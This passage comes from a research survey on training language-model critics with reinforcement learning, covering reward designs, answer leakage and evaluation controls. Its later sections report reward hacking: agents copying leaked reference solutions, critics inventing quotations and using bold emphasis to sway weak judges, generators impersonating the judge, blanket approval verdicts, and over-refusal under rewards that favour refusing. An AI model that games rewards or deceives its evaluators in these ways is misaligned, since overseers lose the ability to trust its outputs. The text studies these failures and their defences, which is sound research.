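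$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\log\frac{\pi_\phi(c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c)}-\frac{U(c)}{\beta}+\log Z\right)^2$$

Suppose the four critiques have utilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The best critique's target probability is then 1.65 times its starting probability, and the worst critique's is about half its starting probability. The first update is equivalent to a policy gradient step with a baseline of $\beta\log Z$, which is 0.55 here. The updates shrink to zero as the critiques' probabilities approach their targets.

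In RCO, untrained critics write all the critiques, and the actors and the judge score them before training begins. This makes training simple, since no other model has to run alongside the critic. But RCO never scores the critiques that the trained critic would write, whereas the policy gradient methods that run the actor during training keep scoring new ones.

Utility also records only whether the refinement is better, not how much better. If the first answer is poor, almost any critique may produce a refinement the judge prefers. All four critiques would then have utilities near 1, and the critic would learn little about which was best.

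### RCO's results on five tasks

Yu and colleagues trained five critics, each from a different base model, on first answers from four actors, all Llama models. During training, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judged the refinements. For testing, they used prompts from other datasets, added a fifth actor and had GPT-4 judge the results. The table gives the critique utility for critics based on Llama-3-8B. Values are multiplied by 100, so 50 means the refinements were no better than the first answers.

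| Source of the critique | Dialogue | Summaries | Questions | Maths | Code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct refinement) | 75.2 | 77.6 | 79.9 | 64.5 | 65.8 | 72.6 |
| Untrained 8B critic | 75.8 | 78.4 | 82.0 | 69.8 | 73.1 | 75.8 |
| 8B critic trained on preferred critiques | 68.7 | 79.0 | 82.4 | 63.8 | 70.5 | 72.9 |
| 8B critic trained with RCO | 87.0 | 86.0 | 94.2 | 76.2 | 78.3 | 84.3 |
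| Untrained 70B critic | 82.6 | 87.8 | 86.3 | 76.2 | 78.1 | 82.2 |

The RCO critic beat direct refinement by 8 to 14 points on every task. But direct refinement already scored 72.6 overall, so most of the improvement over the first answers doesn't require a critic. Training raised the overall utility of all five critics by 8 to 15 points.

Yu and colleagues also ran tests with known answers, where a judge's possible biases can't affect the scores. On GSM8K, the actors' average accuracy rose from 42.1% on their first answers to 54.4% with direct refinement, 58.1% with the untrained 8B critic and 71.0% with the RCO critic. On MATH, the figures were 17.1%, 22.9%, 25.4% and 32.3%. The untrained 70B critic did better than the RCO critic on both tests, reaching 76.1% on GSM8K and 36.9% on MATH, so its lower utility in the table does not mean that it gives worse advice on mathematics.

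Yu and colleagues trained the critic in the third row of the table on a judge's preferences between critiques, without regard to what the actor did with those critiques. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred text in each pair more likely relative to the other. The actors did no better with this critic than with direct refinement. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because DPO uses a different loss and learns only which critique in a pair is better, not by how much.

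A human evaluation of 200 answers supports the idea that a critique can look good without being useful. On question answering, people preferred the DPO critic's critiques to RCO's by 40.0% to 32.5%, with the rest ties. Yet they preferred the refinements that followed RCO's critiques by 47.5% to 37.5%. Each task had only 40 answers, so this reversal could be chance. Across all five tasks, people preferred RCO's critiques by 8.5 points and the resulting refinements by 20.5 points.

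The choice of judge made little difference as long as the judge was reasonably accurate. PairRM, the least accurate judge on a standard test of preferences, produced the worst critic. With the other judges, including the 8B critic's own base model, utility stayed between 82 and 84. The most accurate judge on that test didn't produce the best critic.

### Rewarding the critique's part in the improvement

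A better refinement doesn't prove that the critique helped, because the actor might have improved the text anyway. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, address this with a reward they call TAISCORE. A judge model reads the task, the first answer, the critique and the refinement together. It gives each of the following a score from 1 to 10:

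1. whether the critique identifies an important weakness that is really there;
2. whether the actor followed the critique;
3. whether the part of the answer that the critique targeted improved;
4. whether the critique and the refinement stay faithful to the task.

The judge then gives a final score from 1 to 10, and only this score becomes the reward. No formula connects it to the other four scores. The judge is told to give a high score only when the critique identifies an important problem and the answer improves because the actor followed the critique, and a low score when the answer improves for unrelated reasons.

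Kim and colleagues argue that advice has to suit the actor. In one of their examples, an actor based on Qwen3-8B had to revise a martial-arts story so that calligraphy shaped its characters and themes. An 8B critic suggested local changes, such as adding a rival, and the actor carried out most of them. A 32B critic proposed a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax and the ending. A judge rated the larger critic's critique 9.00 and the smaller critic's 8.33. But the actor adopted only scattered pieces of the larger critic's advice, and scored 3.50 for following it, compared with 8.75 for following the smaller critic's.

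With this actor, replacing the 8B critic with the 32B one raised the average quality of the critiques by 0.13 points out of 10. The actor's average score for following the critiques fell by 0.22, but its revised answers still improved by 0.09 points more than with the 8B critic.

The critic trains with GRPO on four critiques of the same first answer, and comparing them already solves part of the problem that TAISCORE addresses. If the actor would improve its text after any critique, all four refinements get similar rewards and the baseline removes the shared improvement. One refinement can still turn out better by luck, for reasons unrelated to its critique. TAISCORE can reduce this noise if the judge correctly identifies why the text improved. It can also add error if the judge gets the cause wrong, and a judge that reads the critique gives the critic another way to influence its score.

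### Tests of the actor-conditioned reward

Kim and colleagues also train the actor. They collect refinements that a judge prefers to the first answers, and use DPO to make the actor's first attempts more like those refinements. The full method alternates three rounds of critic training with three rounds of actor training, so each new round trains the critic for the current actor, which stays fixed only during that round.

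One experiment isolates the critic's effect by having Qwen3-8B, before any training of its own, revise the same first answers with feedback from different sources. The answers were to writing tasks from WritingBench, which a judge model scores.

| Feedback | Score after revision | Gain over first answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct refinement) | 73.30 | +0.97 |
| The same general critique for every answer | 73.34 | +1.01 |
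| TAISCORE critic's critiques of other answers | 72.88 | +0.55 |
| Untrained 120B critic | 73.82 | +1.49 |
| 8B critic rewarded for the quality of its critique | 74.23 | +1.90 |
| 8B critic rewarded for a better refinement | 74.44 | +2.11 |
| 8B critic rewarded with TAISCORE | 75.11 | +2.78 |

Kim and colleagues ran unusually good controls. Direct refinement accounts for about a third of the TAISCORE critic's gain. When they shuffled the critiques so that each went to the wrong answer, the gain fell from 2.78 to 0.55, so the critic's specific advice matters. But the table doesn't include an untrained 8B critic, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from training.

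TAISCORE leads the reward for a better refinement by 0.67 points on a scale of 100. Part of this lead may come from TAISCORE distinguishing more finely between critiques. The reward for a better refinement can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. If 80% of refinements beat the first answer, all four critiques in a group get a reward of 1 about 41% of the time, and GRPO learns nothing from those groups. TAISCORE has ten values, so such ties are probably less common. Averaging the reward over several refinements, as RCO does, would be a stronger alternative, but Kim and colleagues don't test this in their comparison.

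The actor trained with the TAISCORE critic also wrote slightly better first answers than actors trained with the other critics. Its WritingBench score rose from 72.33 to 75.96, compared with 75.63 when the critic was rewarded for a better refinement and 75.18 when it was rewarded for critique quality. The difference was much larger on long creative texts in HelloBench, where the scores were 53.78, 45.14 and 49.75 respectively. Alternating between critic and actor training raised the WritingBench score further, to 76.72. The published standard deviations come from generating answers three times with the same trained model, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if the critics were retrained.

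Three annotators also compared answers to 50 WritingBench prompts without knowing which model had written them. By majority vote, they preferred the actor trained with TAISCORE to the original actor on 42 prompts and preferred the original on 3. They also preferred the TAISCORE actor to one trained with help from the untrained 120B critic, by 35 prompts to 7. These results make it unlikely that the gains exist only in the judge's scores. But the annotators didn't compare TAISCORE with the reward for a better refinement, so the evidence that TAISCORE is better comes entirely from judge models.

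To check the reward, Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 score 800 refinements using the training judge's instructions. When comparing two critiques that neither judge scored as tied, the judges agreed on the better one 77.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The training signal is therefore not specific to one judge, though two models can share the same mistakes.

The last experiment tests whether a critic should train with the actor it will advise. Kim and colleagues trained three critics in the same way but with different actors, then used each critic to help train Qwen3-8B. The critic trained with Qwen3-8B raised the score by 3.63 points, compared with 2.75 for the one trained with Qwen3-4B and 2.29 for the one trained with Llama-3.2-3B. This fits the idea that advice should suit the actor, but Qwen3-8B was also the largest of the three, and a critic might learn more from a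 stronger actor. Ruling that out would require a critic trained with an actor larger than Qwen3-8B.

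## What do trained critics write: judgements, advice or answers?

A critique can contain a verdict on the actor's answer, a diagnosis of the error, a plan for the next attempt, or the solution itself. Suppose a £40 coat rises 10% in price and then falls 10%, and the actor answers that it costs £40. The right answer is £39.60, and any of these kinds of critique might lead the actor to it.

| Content | Critique |
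|---|---|
| Verdict | This answer is wrong. |
| Diagnosis | The second 10% comes off £44, not £40. |
| Plan | Find the price after the rise, then take 10% of that price off. |
| Solution | The coat costs £39.60. |

The refinement reward is 1 in every case if the actor then answers £39.60. But the critic could have written the plan and the solution from the question alone. It has to recognise that the actor's answer is wrong to give the verdict, and also find out why to give the diagnosis.

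A verdict reveals more when the question has fewer possible answers. For a yes-or-no question, "wrong" reveals the answer. With four options, it raises the chance of guessing correctly from one in four to one in three. In the coat example, it rules out only one price.

### Do the critiques still make sense?

Training on outcomes could cause semantic drift, in which the critic's words lose their ordinary meaning because the critic is rewarded only for their effect on the actor. Akyürek and colleagues found little sign of this in RL4F. Nearly all the critiques they read for sorting and planning were grammatical. The critiques of summaries were worse, and were often repetitive or general, such as "The answer is wrong, it is wrong and should be fixed."

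Akyürek and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may respond better to natural language than to gibberish, so the reward would favour ordinary sentences, but they didn't test this. The KL penalty can't explain the result for sorting, because it was close to zero on that task. Freezing the actor may also help, because two models trained together could develop a private code that a frozen actor can't learn.

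A critique's grammar doesn't reliably show what it means, however. One plan for picking up a kettle had separate steps for extending a hand and reaching for the pot. RL4F's critic wrote that the plan had the person reach for the kettle before reaching for it. Taken literally, this criticism is nonsense, but GPT-3 removed the redundant step in response.

Vague advice sometimes worked too. After the critic wrote that a summary about a rifle magazine lacked important information, GPT-3 added which rifles use the magazine and which companies make it. The same advice would suit almost any short summary, much like an instruction to improve the answer. Such critiques may be one reason RL4F only slightly outperformed direct refinement on summaries.

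### How training changed the verdicts

Xie and colleagues evaluate the verdicts of CTRL's critic with two F1 scores, one for programs that pass the tests and one for programs that fail. The published table seems to have the two labels swapped, because the scores as labelled would require most first attempts to pass, and only 7.88% did. With the labels corrected, the scores and that pass rate imply the following approval rates on CodeContests.

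| Critic | Passing programs approved (%) | Failing programs approved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 66 | 19 |
| After supervised training | 37 | 4 |
| After reinforcement learning | 63 | 10 |

Supervised training made the critic much harsher, and reinforcement learning reversed most of that change for programs that passed. This helps explain why the actor then broke far fewer correct programs. The average of the two F1 scores rose only from 68.6 to 69.1, so it barely reflects the change. These rates are approximate because only about 13 of the 165 first attempts passed in each run.

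The critic's advice also seems to have improved. If the actor revised only the programs that the critic rejected, it repaired about 4.0% of the failing ones after the critic's supervised training and 5.7% after its reinforcement learning.

### Good advice can follow a wrong diagnosis

In one of CTRL's sample problems, the task is to write a function that checks whether every odd position in a list holds an odd number. The actor instead wrote a function that adds up some of the numbers. The critic's analysis wrongly described this function as comparing each number's parity with that of its position. But its verdict, "Incorrect", was right, and so was its advice to check directly whether the numbers at odd positions are odd. The advice only restates the task, although this may be enough for an actor that has misread it.

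In another problem, the actor had to write a program to count the substrings of a string of 0s and 1s that contain at most $k$ 0s or at most $k$ 1s. Its program counted the substrings that met each condition and added the totals, so it counted those that met both conditions twice. For the string 01 with $k=1$, it would return 6 instead of 3. The critic mentioned the overlap but also wrongly claimed that the program ignored some substrings. Subtracting the overlap would have fixed the program. The critic instead advised replacing it with nested loops that check every substring, which is correct but slower.

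Plans like this may be one reason why programs revised with CTRL's critiques ran out of time more often. On LiveCodeBench, 16.6% of them did, compared with 10.5% of the first attempts and 8.9% of the programs revised with GPT-4o's critiques. Xie and colleagues attribute the increase to more comprehensive solutions. Even so, more of the programs revised with CTRL's critiques passed overall.

Retroformer's trained critic also gave a faulty diagnosis in the "Teen Titans" case. It wrote that the agent had failed to find the spin-off series, when the agent had found it and then submitted the original series along with it. Yao and colleagues take this reflection as evidence of better credit assignment. It didn't drift into an unrelated question about a novel, as the untrained critic's did.

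Yao and colleagues also observed that the trained critic separated its reflection from its new plan. They call this emergent because they had not trained or prompted the critic to do it. But their HotPotQA prompt asks the critic to diagnose the failure and devise a new plan, so training may simply have made it follow the prompt better.

In AlfWorld, the trained critic mostly summarised the failed plan and compared it with the task description. Yao and colleagues found that this stopped the actor from repeating its failures and narrowed its search. One reflection printed with their AlfWorld prompts is about an agent that had to heat a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but kept examining the stove burner. It identifies the loop and then gives the whole solution: take the mug, heat it on the burner, and put it in the machine. Another reflection in the same prompts suggests finding a different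 task, such as looking for a book to read. The paper doesn't state which model wrote either reflection.

A critic can correctly judge an answer wrong without helping the actor fix it. In an example from Xi and colleagues, the critic recognised a wrong answer after Stage I, which rewards only verdicts, but its advice was poor and the actor failed again. After Stage II, the critic gave better advice on the same answer and the actor succeeded.

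The actor can also misapply good advice, as GPT-3 did with the bus plan. In another of RL4F's samples, a plan had someone pay for items before going to the hardware store. The critic pointed this out, but GPT-3 moved the payment to another wrong place. The critic found a real flaw in three of the four planning samples that Akyürek and colleagues print, but GPT-3 made a good edit in only one.

### When the critique contains the answer

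A critic that can solve the task may simply write down the solution, which is known as answer leakage. Let $p$ be the probability that the critic's own solution is right on a task the actor got wrong, and $g$ the probability that the actor succeeds after reading advice. If the actor copies any solution it reads, leakage earns more reward than advice whenever

$$p>g$$

On hard tasks, a critic can get more reward by writing answers than by giving critiques, even if it can solve few of the problems itself. With a critic trained by CTRL, the actor repaired about 5% of its wrong programs on CodeContests in one round. A critic that could solve 6% of the problems the actor failed would get more reward by writing the programs itself.

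CTRL prompts the critic not to give direct solutions, but the reward doesn't enforce this, and Xie and colleagues don't report how many critiques contain code. None of their three printed samples does, but the critique of the program about numbers in a circle comes close. It names a suitable data structure, explains how to treat equal and unequal neighbours, and describes the final check, so the actor only has to turn these steps into code.

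Length limits can make leakage harder. RL4F's sorting critiques can have at most 20 tokens, which is too few to write out many of the longer lists. Its summary critiques can have 150, and GPT-3 sometimes copied from them. One summary claimed that a woman had never had the courage to ask a man on a date, when in the story he wanted to ask her. The critic advised mentioning that he was unsure how to ask. GPT-3 added this as a new sentence in almost the same words but left the false claim. In another case, GPT-3 copied the supervised critic's remark about friendships "mentioned in the text" into the summary. If the reward is based on word overlap, the critic can therefore be rewarded for its own words.

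A critique that leaks the solution is legitimate help if the critic worked out the solution by itself and the user only wants the right answer, but it is cheating if the critic got the solution from information it won't have when deployed. CTRL's warm start carries this risk, because an example critique could use the hints from the test results without mentioning them.

Leakage also makes critics less useful for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that people find hard to check. Xi et al. and Xie et al. both present their critics as steps towards scalable oversight. Someone who can't tell whether the coat costs £40 gains little from a critic that only answers "£39.60", because they now have two answers and no explanation to help them choose.

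A critic that is better at the task than the actor could give the answer directly, and the actor would only have to copy it. When the critic is weaker, leaking its answer helps only if it can tell when to do so. Suppose the actor solves 80 of 100 tasks and the critic solves 60, including 8 of the 20 that the actor fails. The score would fall to 60 if the actor always copied the critic's answer, but rise to 88 if the critic gave its answer only on those 8 tasks.

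Having the same model do the tasks alone can test whether a critic is passing on its own solutions. Retroformer's experiments come close to this test. When Yao and colleagues trained LongChat to act, it completed fewer than 60% of the AlfWorld tasks, but as a critic it helped GPT-3 complete all of them. The critic therefore probably didn't merely pass on solutions it could have carried out itself, although a better training method might have made LongChat a stronger actor.

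Yu and colleagues compare RCO with Aligner, a 7-billion-parameter model that rewrites an answer instead of criticising it. On their scale, where 50 means no improvement over the first answer, Aligner scored 46.9 and RCO's 8-billion-parameter critic scored 84.3. Advice clearly worked better than Aligner's rewrites, but the two models were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't show that advice is better in general.

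### Controls that isolate the critique's effect

Researchers can find out which part of a critique helps by changing what the actor reads and measuring its next score.

| What the actor reads instead of the critique | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| An instruction to improve the answer | Whether the critique adds anything to a second attempt |
| A critique of a different task | Whether the advice has to fit the task |
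| A critique of another attempt at the same task | Whether the advice has to fit the actor's error |
| Only the verdict | Whether the rest of the critique adds anything |
| The same critique with the solution masked | Whether the critique helps without the solution |

The most common of these controls is direct refinement, where the model is told only to improve the answer. Trained critics beat direct refinement in RL4F, RCO and the writing experiments by Kim and colleagues, although the difference was negligible on RL4F's sorting task. Kim and colleagues also tried giving the model critiques written for other answers, which helped slightly less than direct refinement.

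The papers on RL4F, Retroformer, CTRL and Critique-RL don't report any of the other four controls. Swapping critiques between two attempts at the same task would be especially informative, because it would distinguish criticism of an attempt from general advice about the task. In the coat example, the plan would still help an actor that had made a different mistake, but the diagnosis might not.

Masking is harder to do well. If the critique of the coat problem ends with "so subtract £4.40 from £44", removing "£39.60" hides very little. A fair test would also have to mask any step that leaves the actor only trivial work.

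In CTRL, the condition closest to a bare verdict gives the actor only the test results. These contain more information than a verdict, yet on CodeContests they raised accuracy by less than a third as much as the trained critic did. A failure verdict alone is therefore not enough for this actor, and advice probably contributed much of the trained critic's gain.

Other results suggest that a second attempt can help even when the critic's verdict is wrong. Xi and colleagues tested their critics on TheoremQA, a set of questions from mathematics, physics, engineering and finance, using actors the critics had not trained with.

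| Actor | Critic | Right verdicts (%) | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Supervised | 24.4 | 21.6 | 29.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Critique-RL | 51.1 | 21.6 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Supervised | 23.0 | 21.4 | 21.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Critique-RL | 46.6 | 21.4 | 23.5 |

A critic that approved every answer would have been right about 21.5% of the time, so the supervised critic probably approved nearly all of them. The DeepSeek actor still improved by 8.1 points after reading its critiques, almost as much as with Critique-RL. Most of this gain probably came from making a second attempt, but we can't be sure without a direct refinement result. The Qwen actor gained almost nothing from the supervised critic, so the value of a second attempt has to be measured separately for each actor.

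Critique-RL's critic also kept its lead on MATH when Xi and colleagues supplied the true verdict, but that result doesn't show whether the critic gave a diagnosis, a plan or the solution.

Xi and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 600 critiques, with the correct answers and worked solutions for reference. It judged 96.2% of the verdicts correct and 93.3% of the critiques high quality. However, the sample included only critiques after which the actor corrected a wrong answer. In about 23 of these cases, the actor did so even though the critic had approved the wrong answer.

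Because only successful critiques were rated, the ratings also can't show whether good critiques succeed more often. If 93% of the failed critiques were also high quality, quality would have made no difference to the outcome. A more informative study would have people rate critiques from before and after training, including those that failed, without knowing how the actor responded. The raters could also record whether each critique revealed the solution.

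## Can a critic earn reward with text that does not help?

A critic can earn reward without helping if the reward measures the task poorly, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a clear, sensible critique may lead the actor to write a program that passes the tests but fails on other inputs. A critique's style doesn't show whether hacking has occurred, since even an ungrammatical critique helps if it leads the actor to write a program that works. The sign of hacking is a reward that rises while a sounder measure of the same task stays level or falls.

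No published experiment seems to track both a critic's reward and how much its text helps while the critic learns to advise a frozen actor. Most of the evidence comes from similar kinds of training.

| How the critic could earn the reward | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The refinement shares more words with the reference but is no better | Only argued |
| The refinement passes incomplete tests | Seen in a related setting (models that write code) |
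| The text exploits errors in a reward model | Seen in a related setting (models that do the task themselves) |
| The critique sways a judge model by length, emphasis or invention | Seen in critic training |
| The critic gives nearly every answer the same verdict | Seen in critic training, with a reward that paid only for objections |
| The wording works on the actor but means nothing to a person | Seen in a related setting (models that write prompts) |

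In both cases from critic training, the critic's text went to a judge, and no actor revised its answer. The critic can affect the score directly when the scorer reads the critique, as with TAISCORE and Retroformer's reward model, but only through the actor when the scorer reads just the refinement.

### Word overlap

RL4F's summaries answer questions about a passage, and the reward is their word overlap with a reference. Suppose the question is why a shop closed, and the reference is "The shop closed because the owner retired." The scores use the F1 form of ROUGE.

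| Refinement | True? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner retired | Yes | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The shop closed because the owner died | No | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| The shop closed because the owner retired | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The long false answer scores higher than the short true one. A critic could also raise the reward from 0.57 to 1.00 by advising the actor to repeat the question in its answer, which adds no information. That advice would apply to many short answers, so the critic could learn to give it without reading the passage.

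Nobody has shown that RL4F's critic learned to earn reward with text that does not help. On summaries, the critic raised ROUGE while BLEURT hardly changed, which is what reward hacking would look like. But BERTScore also improved, and a small real gain could produce the same pattern.

Akyürek and colleagues did well to include two metrics that the critic wasn't trained on, BLEURT and BERTScore. But such metrics can reveal hacking only if they don't share the reward's weaknesses, and these two, like the reward, compare the refinement with the reference. An answer that differs from the reference by one false word might score well on all of them. A better check would be to ask people whether each summary is true to the passage.

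### Incomplete tests

CTRL rewards the critic when the actor's program passes every unit test. If no test uses an empty list, the critic loses no reward for a critique that leads the actor to mishandle empty lists. But the critic isn't shown the tests, and the actor only submits a program, so the critic has few ways to exploit gaps in the tests on purpose.

Agents that can search a computer have more ways to earn reward without solving the task. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes an early training run in which some coding agents recovered the reference solution from build folders and cached copies. In one environment, they did so in 12% of all attempts and 43% of the attempts that earned a reward. The developers then removed the leaked files and protected the tests. By analogy, a critic advising such an agent could earn the same reward by telling it where to find the solution.

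Training is most likely to reinforce hacks when legitimate successes are rare. *Kevin* (2025) describes training a model to write fast code for graphics processors. A small model often copied the reference implementation it was supposed to replace, and these copies were probably the only outputs that earned a reward. GRPO makes this worse because it gives a large advantage to a lone success in a group. At the 5% repair rate of CTRL's critic on CodeContests, two thirds of groups of eight would contain no legitimate success, and a single exploit in one of those groups would get all of the positive signal.

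Switching to a stronger model reduced the copying in *Kevin* but didn't end the reward hacking. The stronger model optimised the easy operations and called the existing library for the computationally heavy ones, until the developers gave zero reward to any program that called it.

Fresh tests are a good defence against a critic that exploits gaps in the training tests. CTRL's evaluation partly provides them, because its benchmarks have their own tests. A critic that had only learned to exploit gaps in the training tests would probably not have improved results on those benchmarks. But test suites can share gaps, so it would be more convincing to write new tests after training and count how many of the "repaired" programs fail them.

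### Reward models

A reward model learns from a limited set of examples, and its predictions become less reliable as training moves the text away from those examples. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) reports that with two existing reward models that score each step of a solution, the reward rose quickly while the solutions became repetitive and less accurate.

Other evidence of reward hacking is weaker than described. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write short biographies using ArmoRM, a general-purpose reward model, and describes the result as reward hacking. The share of correct facts fell from 69.6% to 65.4% for Qwen3-8B with four-sentence biographies, but it rose by between 1.6 and 7 points in the other three combinations of model and length. The paper also reports that training with a reward model for code lowered one model's score on HumanEval from 91.5%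 to 89.0%. This is a difference of about four problems, and the same model gained 3.2 points on another benchmark.

All of these models were doing the task themselves. Among critics, Retroformer's was especially exposed to this problem because the same reward model trained it and picked the reflection to use, so an error in the reward model could affect both steps. The published success rates come from the environments, though, so reward hacking could have lowered them but not inflated them.

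OpenAI's CriticGPT, a critic of computer code, also learned from a reward model. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and to rate critiques of the programs. They trained a reward model to predict the ratings and used PPO to train the critic to raise the predicted rating.

Critiques that listed more problems were more likely to include the inserted bug, but also more likely to include trivial complaints or bugs that didn't exist. If the reward had counted only the bugs found, the critic could have earned more reward by listing every conceivable fault. The contractors had instructions to prefer accurate and concise critiques, and the trained critic wrote shorter critiques than ChatGPT. It invented fewer bugs, but it could also be less thorough.

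CriticGPT then uses a search to adjust this balance. It samples 28 critiques and chooses the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward model score}+\lambda\times\text{number of passages criticised}$$

Suppose one critique scores 1.0 and criticises two passages, while another scores 0.4 and criticises five, and each criticised passage adds $\lambda$ to the total. With $\lambda=0.1$, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the shorter critique gets the higher reward. With $\lambda=0.3$, they are 1.6 and 1.9, and the longer one does. McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance is best for training. For a frozen actor, it would depend on how often the actor breaks a correct program in response to an invented bug.

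### Judge models

The best evidence that critics learn to exploit a scorer comes from Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a Gemini model to play two roles in a debate about mathematics problems, a generator that solves the problem and a critic that argues the solution is wrong. A weaker frozen model votes eight times on whether the answer is correct. If six votes favour the generator, it gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

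When critiques could be any length, they grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's bias towards longer text. A limit of 50 to 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding it, stopped the critic from dominating. At 150 words, the critic used more bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated again.

The critic behaved worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to 50 words. It routinely made up quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the question, often in bold or capital letters. The judge was easily swayed, and averaging eight votes doesn't help because it reduces random variation but not a bias that all eight votes share.

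Even so, training with this critic improved the generator. With the stronger judge and word limits, the generator's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when it trained against the judge alone and 77.3% when it trained on the true answers. Without a critic, the generator learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and these appeared in about 90% of its solutions less than a third of the way through training. A critic could learn to request such comments from a frozen actor, even though the actor itself can't learn from the reward.

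A critic could earn reward with unhelpful text in methods such as RCO, where a judge compares the refinement with the first answer. If the judge favours long answers, advice to add detail will earn a reward whether or not the detail helps. A judge that also reads the critique, as in TAISCORE, may accept false criticism. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, asked three models whether each of 49 critiques was correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time, GPT-5 mini 49% and GPT-4o mini 27%. When the models instead compared the main points of each critique with those of a human critique, the figures were 92%, 86% and 73%. The sample is small, but the improvement is large enough to suggest that judges need something to check a critique against.

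How the judge uses the critique also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested five pairings of models and tasks without training the critics. In three of them, a critic improved the judge's decisions by 7 to 16 points. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

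### Checking the critic's claims

An external validator is a stronger defence, because emphatic wording can't change its result. In RLAC, the critic has to name one specific error in the generator's output. For a biography, this is a claim that is likely to be false, which the validator checks against Wikipedia. For a program, it is a test case that the program is likely to fail. The critic gets a reward of 1 if the validator confirms the failure and 0 otherwise, while the generator gets the opposite.

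This raised the share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies from 65.3% to 88.9% with Qwen3-8B. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% but needed 5.7 times as many checks. In a similar experiment with a smaller model, Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's results with random ones, and the share of correct facts fell slightly below its starting value.

RLAC also trains the generator, so these results don't show what would happen with a frozen actor. The same reward could be used to train a frozen actor's critic, but it would reward true criticism even if it didn't help the actor, so the critic would still need a refinement reward. It would also reward finding a trivial error as much as finding a serious one, and many faults in an essay or a plan have no validator.

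People can check claims that no program can. McAleese and colleagues had contractors edit CriticGPT's critiques, and the edited critiques contained fewer trivial or invented problems than CriticGPT's own and were no less thorough. This takes a lot of time; contractors spent about 50 minutes on each critique they wrote without help.

Critiques can also influence the people who check them. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second reviewer who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer was substantially worse than its rating. Without critiques, second reviewers rated only 6% of the "flawless" answers that poorly. Real problems found by CriticGPT probably explain much of the difference, but false ones may have persuaded some reviewers. An audit should therefore have people test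 each claim, for example by running the code, instead of asking them whether the critique seems right.

### One verdict for every answer

Rewarding the critic directly for correct verdicts removes the incentive to persuade anyone, but it allows another shortcut. If 80% of the first answers are right, a critic that always says "correct" is right 80% of the time, and a critic that can find errors may be right no more often.

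| Critic | Right answers approved (%) | Wrong answers flagged (%) | Correct verdicts (%) | Average of the first two columns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "correct" | 100 | 0 | 80 | 50 |
| Finds many of the errors | 85 | 60 | 80 | 72.5 |

A critic can also earn the refinement reward without helping. If the actor doesn't change approved answers, a critic that approves everything still earns an average of 0.8. Comparing the refinements with the first answers would show that the critic had added nothing.

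GRPO also makes the habit hard to train away, because the critic learns nothing from an answer once all its critiques give the same verdict. A larger reward for correct verdicts on wrong answers wouldn't help, because GRPO's scaling cancels the difference. It is better to train on equal numbers of right and wrong answers and to report accuracy on each kind separately.

In the debate experiments, the critic often conceded early in training that a solution was correct, but it rarely did so by the end. The prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, but the critic earned reward only by persuading the judge that the solution was wrong.

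No direct evidence shows that rewarding correct verdicts makes a critic give the same verdict every time, and one check found no sign of it. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) trains a single model to criticise its own reasoning as it works. The model judged 21% of its final answers and 23% of its reasoning steps incorrect. The figure for steps is close to the 19.1% that automatic labels marked incorrect, but this doesn't show that the model flagged the right steps, since flagging a fifth of them at random would produce a similar total.

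In a related setting, *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models trained on images and text refused harmless requests too often when the reward favoured refusing. When the reward depended only on an answer's format, it rose to 4.7 times its initial value, while accuracy rose to only 1.1 times its initial value.

A correct verdict can also come with a bad critique. Wang and colleagues studied models that critique two answers and choose the better one. Between 20% and 30% of the correct choices came with flawed critiques, because a model that guesses is right half the time. Models that hadn't been trained specifically as critics, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, did this too, so reinforcement learning isn't the only cause.

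To fix this, they give extra reward when the verdict is correct and the critique makes the same main points as a human critique. This improved both models they tested it on. They measured the match with F1 rather than recall, because recall tended to cause reward hacking. Recall is the share of the human's points that the critique includes, so adding claims can never lower it.

### Wording that works only on a model

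A critic might also find wording that steers the actor but means nothing to people, as prompt generators have done. *RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used reinforcement learning to find prompts of two or five tokens for frozen models such as RoBERTa and GPT-2. One of its best prompts for changing a sentence's sentiment was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either".

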